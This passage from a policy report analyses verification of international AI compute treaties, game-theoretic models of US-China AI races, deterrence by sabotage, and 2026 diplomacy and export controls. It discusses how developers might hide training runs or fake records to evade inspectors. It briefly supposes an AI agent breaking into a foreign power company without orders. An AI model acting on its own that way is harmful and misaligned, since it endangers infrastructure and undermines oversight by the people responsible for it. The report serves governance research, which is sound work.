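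The proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed would reach the strictest limit in a little over a day, 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and the loosest limit in just over three years.

Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right, so it provides little evidence of how governments would behave in a dispute over AI.

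### Sampling the records of training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips were used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip save, at random moments, a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and ask for the matching records, which should fail to reproduce the fingerprints if they are false.

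Inspectors need only one chip from a forbidden run. If a fraction φ of a developer's chips took part, and each has a 95 percent chance of having saved a fingerprint that month, a sample of s chips exposes the run with probability

1 − (1 − 0.95φ)ˢ.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s carries out a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month. The run takes about 3,800 chips, so inspectors have to sample 63 chips for a 90 percent chance of catching it. If several owners with a combined 10 million chips might be working together, inspectors have to sample about 6,300.

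Shavit's paper also gives a rough estimate that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size across 10 million somewhat faster chips worldwide, if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Covering the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 470 inspectors if nothing else changed. Catching only runs ten times as large would take a tenth as many. These figures leave out the cost of equipping the chips.

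The scheme also requires solving several technical problems. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Inspectors can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so they would have to exempt some chips. They also need a way to check a developer's record of a training run without repeating the whole run, and a developer might fabricate a record that passes the check.

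More recent work tries to make the records easier to check. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes certificates that let an outsider check a training run with little computation and compare fingerprints of its data with known collections of text. Developers can certify the inputs and outputs of their evaluations in a similar way. However, the system does not check how they score the answers, so a valid certificate would not prove that a model had passed a safety test.

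### Sensors and chips that report on their own use

Monitoring built into chips would give the most complete picture, according to Baker and colleagues, but inspectors would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. The technology is also far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility, and those closest to ready mostly help with monitoring and administration. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including usage meters on chips, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are still in research and development.

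Monitoring devices outside the chips could work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would record the traffic between a data center and the outside world, so that inspectors could later compare it with what the operator had declared. It would only help with data centers that inspectors already know about.

Power readings are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), three detection rules each misclassified five other kinds of computing load as AI training in at least 97 percent of cases. Inspectors can instead compare a chip's power use with a list of declared tasks. This worked in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) when the list was complete, but when a declared task was missing, the check could raise false alarms or no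 alarm at all. Both methods seem more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for concluding that someone has cheated.

If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they could insist that the owner turn them off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require this, with continuing checks that the chips stay off. Owners would then have a strong reason to help make monitoring work.

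Engineers have begun small trials of verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which repeats declared computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo is confident that verification is possible, but it sells this kind of engineering and so has a financial interest in that conclusion. Its pilot is also much smaller than a data center.

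Overall assessments of verification vary in optimism. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that inspectors could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some agreements would need major investment. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. These views are compatible because a system can be possible in principle but still take years to develop. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the available methods as varying in maturity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that it may be very difficult to build verification that holds up against highly capable AI.

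### Whistle-blowers and intelligence

Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programs ready to use now, since they need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the project. If each insider has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the violation within a year, the chance of exposure in that year is 87 percent for a secret project with 200 people, but only 18 percent for one with 20. As AI systems take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, so whistle-blower programs will become less effective at a time when violations could do the most harm.

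Governments can make violations easier to detect by paying and protecting informants. Scher suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It gives whistle-blowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Companies, however, can discourage people from speaking up. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, thezvi thinks they may deter others from talking to evaluators.

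Inspectors could also interview researchers, and intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals or communications. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for agencies to watch the most important of them. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, but a government that learns of a breach from a spy may be unable to show others its evidence, which makes a joint response harder.

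### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses this episode to argue that AI inspections will face the same conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

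The conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets may be worse for AI, because one data center can serve customers, researchers and the military. Records of chip use could show how often a company runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Better AI helps inspectors find violations in these records, but it also helps them find secrets. A government therefore has to consider what a rival might extract from the same records years later.

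The article proposes separating the evidence of compliance from the secret, and letting the inspected side check what inspectors collect and keep. Shavit's fingerprints are an attempt at such a separation, since inspectors could use them without learning the model's weights or training data. The idea also has support outside the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. In 2023, Shavit found the cryptographic methods then available too inefficient for the largest training runs. According to *Proving the Negative*, it is conjecture whether any such separation would hold against a hostile state.

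### When less computing power is enough

Chip counts, satellite images and sampling all measure computing power, which is only a stand-in for capability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms cut that number by two thirds each year. After two years, about 11,000 chips would be enough, close to the smallest site that satellite images reliably reveal. After four years, about 1,200 would be enough. In the example with 100,000 H100s, the monthly sample would also have to grow from 63 chips to 189 if a forbidden run needed only a third of the computing power.

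Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to cover more companies and universities, and more sites would be too small to find. Governments could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The rest would be hard to find because much of this research takes few chips.

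OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would not need lowering as algorithms improve, but inspectors can measure perplexity only with access to the model itself, not from outside a building. Algorithmic progress therefore makes an agreement depend more on embedded evaluators and less on counting chips. Evaluators can examine only the models a developer lets them see, so whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies would have to find hidden projects.

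### Knowing what a rival can do and what it is doing

Models of AI races seem to differ on whether transparency helps. Close rivals in the 2013 Oxford model often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, firms find it harder to cooperate when they learn of each other's progress late.

Firms in the pacing game can respond to their rivals' conduct, unlike teams in the Oxford model. The sooner a firm would detect a breach, the less its rival gains by committing one.

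An agreement works best if it reveals a lot about developers' conduct and little about their models' capabilities. For example, an evaluator could confirm that a developer waited 75 days before using a new model for research without disclosing how good the model was. But the two kinds of information can't always be separated. If developers agree on a maximum capability, a report that one of them has stopped at the limit also shows the others how capable its model is.

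If the agreement then collapses, the developers will race with whatever they have learned about each other. In the Oxford model, the risk of disaster for two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 is 33 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both capabilities are public. Suppose an agreement makes both teams completely safe for as long as it holds, but its inspections reveal their capabilities. Signing it then reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of holding. If the inspections kept capabilities secret, any chance of holding would reduce the risk.

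## Rivalry between governments

A government can fine a company, inspect its data centers or shut them down, but nobody can do the same to the United States or China. Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that this is hard beyond a state's borders. Both countries can also veto United Nations Security Council action. An agreement between them would therefore last only as long as both wanted to keep it.

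States also compete for military power, and they have accepted shared dangers to get it. During the Cold War, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded, so that they could respond even if communications broke down. He did this knowing that it made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Governments face similar choices about how much control to hand over to AI. In September 2026, the US secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

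### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure. The second state responds, and both can end up in more danger even though neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

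AI makes it hard to tell whether a country is preparing to defend itself or to attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. A system that tracks an enemy's missiles to warn of an attack might also help destroy them on the ground. In a crisis, the enemy might therefore launch its missiles before they could be destroyed.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American developers had to stay at the frontier as the best defense against attacks using Chinese models. But Beijing can't be sure that Washington would use such a lead only for defense. Two months earlier, the Chinese security official Chen Yixin had warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

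### When both states would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* works out when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. In this model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win.

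The choice depends on four quantities:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win safely than to lose to a safe rival. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** a catastrophe is worth −C to both states.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how far luck can outweigh a lead.

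If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. Write Q for the rival's chance of winning when both choose alike. A state whose rival pauses does better to pause too if

C > W × Q × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to pause only if

C > 0.85 × W × Q × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.15 − 1.

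For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. When the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50 to 69 percent but adds a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. That is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing is harder to justify when the rival races. It lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 percent and reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent, because the reckless rival will probably win.

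The next table gives the outcome for different values of C when one state is ahead.

| Leader's lead | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A small lead makes a joint pause harder to reach. The laggard would probably lose if both sides were careful, so it has to fear catastrophe more before it agrees to pause. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is willing to pause alone once C passes 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of finishing first from 12 to 38 percent.

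A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty, σ, also makes a pause easier, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race. With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the first threshold is again 0.8 and the second is only 2.2.

The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a state that pauses will build a perfectly safe superintelligence. Suppose a pause slowed a state just as much but cut the risk only from 15 to 10 percent. Evenly matched states would then agree to pause only if C were above 6.0, instead of 1.6. A government has much less reason to pause if it doubts its scientists could make good use of the time.

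The effect of this rivalry on safety depends largely on how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be. The paper argues that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse, noting that 28 countries signed a declaration about AI's dangers at Bletchley Park in 2023 and that several then set up safety institutes. This is weak evidence, because signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government. The paper also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

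### A leader and a frustrated laggard

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait and learn before deploying a technology. In each period, a state decides whether to deploy and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version it can build is also the one it understands least. As it learns more, it can get the same performance with less danger.

A simplified example shows why a government that is behind might not wait. If it deploys now, it has a 39 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance that nothing happens and the leader goes on to win safely. If it waits, the leader is sure to win safely. A disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e, the enmity between them. Deploying halves the chance of a rival's victory, which is worth 0.5e, but adds an expected loss of 0.11 from disaster.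 It is therefore worthwhile if e is above 0.22. If worse technology gave the government only a 9 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, e would have to exceed 0.55.

If that laggard caught up, it might get the same performance with a 1 percent risk of disaster instead of 11 percent. Catching up can therefore make a capable and hostile laggard safer. But it makes a laggard more dangerous if it was previously too weak or not hostile enough to gamble, because it now has a reason to deploy. The danger is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it gives up.

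In the 2013 Oxford model, a public race is most dangerous when the teams are evenly matched, but the model leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some experimental support to the idea that developers who are behind act recklessly. It presents its results as evidence that competitive pressure can make risky development attractive even to those who bear the risk.

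Other countries could in theory make a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice to do either. They think reducing hostility may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if both sides prefer it to a race. When the rewards of supremacy are high, however, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

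### Racing to win

People who argue for racing fear what a rival government would do if it won. Anthropic writes in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments and companies. More powerful AI could make such a government much harder to resist, at home and abroad.

Supporters also argue that a country that stops alone gains little safety because its rival carries on. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Supporters add that a country that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety, which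 it can't do if its rival is level.

These are good arguments against one country stopping alone, but not against a pause that binds both countries, unless the rival would cheat undetected or the leading country thinks it can win safely anyway.

### Racing as a trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also count against racing. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If China believed that an American superintelligence could disarm it, China would have a strong reason to attack before the United States finished building it. The United States would have the same reason to attack a Chinese project.

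The race would also raise the risk of losing control of an AI assumed to be stronger than any army. Even if people kept control, those in charge could use the AI against their own citizens as well as foreign enemies, so winning might destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, structured like a stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable.

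Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the case for racing because they doubt that a lead would let a government dominate its rivals at all. Someone who wants to race therefore has to believe that the advantage is large enough to be worth the danger but won't provoke a rival into starting a war. That could be true if the rival noticed the lead too late or was too weak to act.

States may fail to cooperate even when the problem is a trust dilemma. In the moratorium model with evenly matched states, a trust dilemma arises only when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and mutual racing is still an equilibrium throughout that range. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or that defeat would be almost as bad as catastrophe, may not see the problem as a trust dilemma.

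### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third course in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If a state races to build superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Each state expects this and so doesn't try. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

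Deterrence by sabotage is attractive mainly because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. Suppose a successful attempt to dominate AI is worth 10 to a state, a sabotaged attempt is worth -5, and holding back is worth 0. The state holds back if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. Hendrycks and his co-authors also argued that rivals could sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopted deterrence as a policy, so states should make it more stable. They suggested agreeing on which steps would follow which provocations, and building data centers away from cities.

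The nuclear analogy is weakest on timing. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack with the missiles it has left, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival's AI is ready, so the saboteur needs to know when a dash has begun. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI development becomes more automated gradually, and no obvious point separates ordinary research from a dash. States may therefore attack legitimate projects by acting early, or act too late because they waited for certainty.

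Sabotage also requires knowing where the project is, and a state might hide even a large site. Destroying a data center doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. If concealment cut the chance of successful sabotage from 80 to 50 percent in the example, the expected payoff of the dash would rise from -2 to 2.5.

The threat of sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. An attack on a data center in a nuclear-armed country might kill people and would probably bring retaliation. A cyberattack is less provocative, but the victim may blame the wrong state or mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. Protecting AI from thieves also creates a security dilemma. Hidden, well-guarded data centers keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but they also make sabotage harder, so a rival may take them as a sign that the country is about to race ahead.

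### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Amodei proposed slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. The next day, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). On September 14, he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy". IANS reported that at the end of the month he said there would probably be no second place. In the moratorium model, this belief corresponds to W close to 1, where racing is most attractive.

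China objected to a different part of Amodei's plan. He wanted cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from it, as Stan (2026) describes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A foreign ministry spokesperson replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither the ministry nor the newspaper rejected joint work on safety, and the ministry called for all parties to work together.

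Later in September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could explain that nobody had ordered it. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

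The channel doesn't slow either country down. After the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

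The two leaders went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had given details of what these would be or when they would apply. According to Frudd, Trump also told a reporter that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

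Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty, the Los Angeles Times reported. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and a full pause would be hardest. The understandings of 2026 are close to the easy end because they restrict military uses of AI but not its development.

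Amodei argues that countries could accept a speed limit on AI progress without losing much strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. If the United States and China both halved their rate of progress, the American lead in capability would stay the same, and China would need twice as long to reach the current American level. But unlike the missile treaties, which preserved a balance, a speed limit would preserve the American lead. China therefore has less reason to accept one unless it fears an accident more than it minds being second, or gets something in return.

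### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting computing power in data centers outside China.

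Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent but are held back by a shortage of computing power. If so, tighter export controls would lengthen the American lead. In an earlier essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Amodei called such controls vital to keeping democracies at the forefront.

A longer lead gives the leader time for safety work, but only if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead. The Oxford model assumes it is, whereas Trump cites the American lead as a reason not to slow down. If the government wants to keep the whole lead, export controls make the United States stronger without making its AI safer.

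Controls also affect whether China would agree to slow down. In the moratorium model's example, China would join a pause if the harm from a catastrophe were at least 1.6 with no American lead, but that threshold would rise to 2.8 with a lead of 0.1. The wider lead would also make the United States readier to pause whatever China did, lowering its threshold from 8.9 to 4.3. Longer leads bring the danger that Stafford and colleagues describe, in which a hostile laggard takes risks because it can't win by being careful. This danger lasts until the laggard is too far behind to try.

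China regards the export controls as an attempt to hold it back, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has impeded an international safety framework. The events of November only partly support that argument. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules, but three days after the announcement Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls have not prevented talks on easier subjects. They might still prevent an agreement on the speed of AI development, because China would have to open its data centers to inspectors from a country that is trying to limit its computing power.

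Washington could offer to relax controls in exchange for verified limits, much like the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. Amodei would keep the controls in place during negotiations, and Trump said in September that a leader does not "open it up". The offer may also lose value over time. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 as China builds up its own chip industry, although he thought that industry was many years behind. Chips made in China would also be harder for foreign inspectors to count.

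### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Such talk can discourage cooperation and careful work and lead others to start racing. They recommended presenting AI as a shared effort for the common good.

Talk of a race could help start one. In the stag hunt from the start of the report, a player should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If talk of a race lowers a state's confidence in its rival's caution from 70 to 60 percent, that state starts to race. Its rival sees this and races too, which seems to confirm the talk.

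Later events fit the warning in some respects. In arguing against a moratorium, the American Enterprise Institute treated one company's plans as evidence of what China would do. It cited the announcement by Alibaba's chief executive of a plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Amodei's essay had a similar problem. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, which may have reassured readers in Washington but gave Beijing a reason to dismiss a plan that needed its help.

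It is harder to show that talk of a race caused the race. The United States and China had commercial and military reasons to develop AI anyway, and leaders may talk of a race because they have already decided to compete. Such talk has not ruled out cooperation either. At a press conference on November 20, Trump announced the joint guardrails with Xi and also told reporters that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins".
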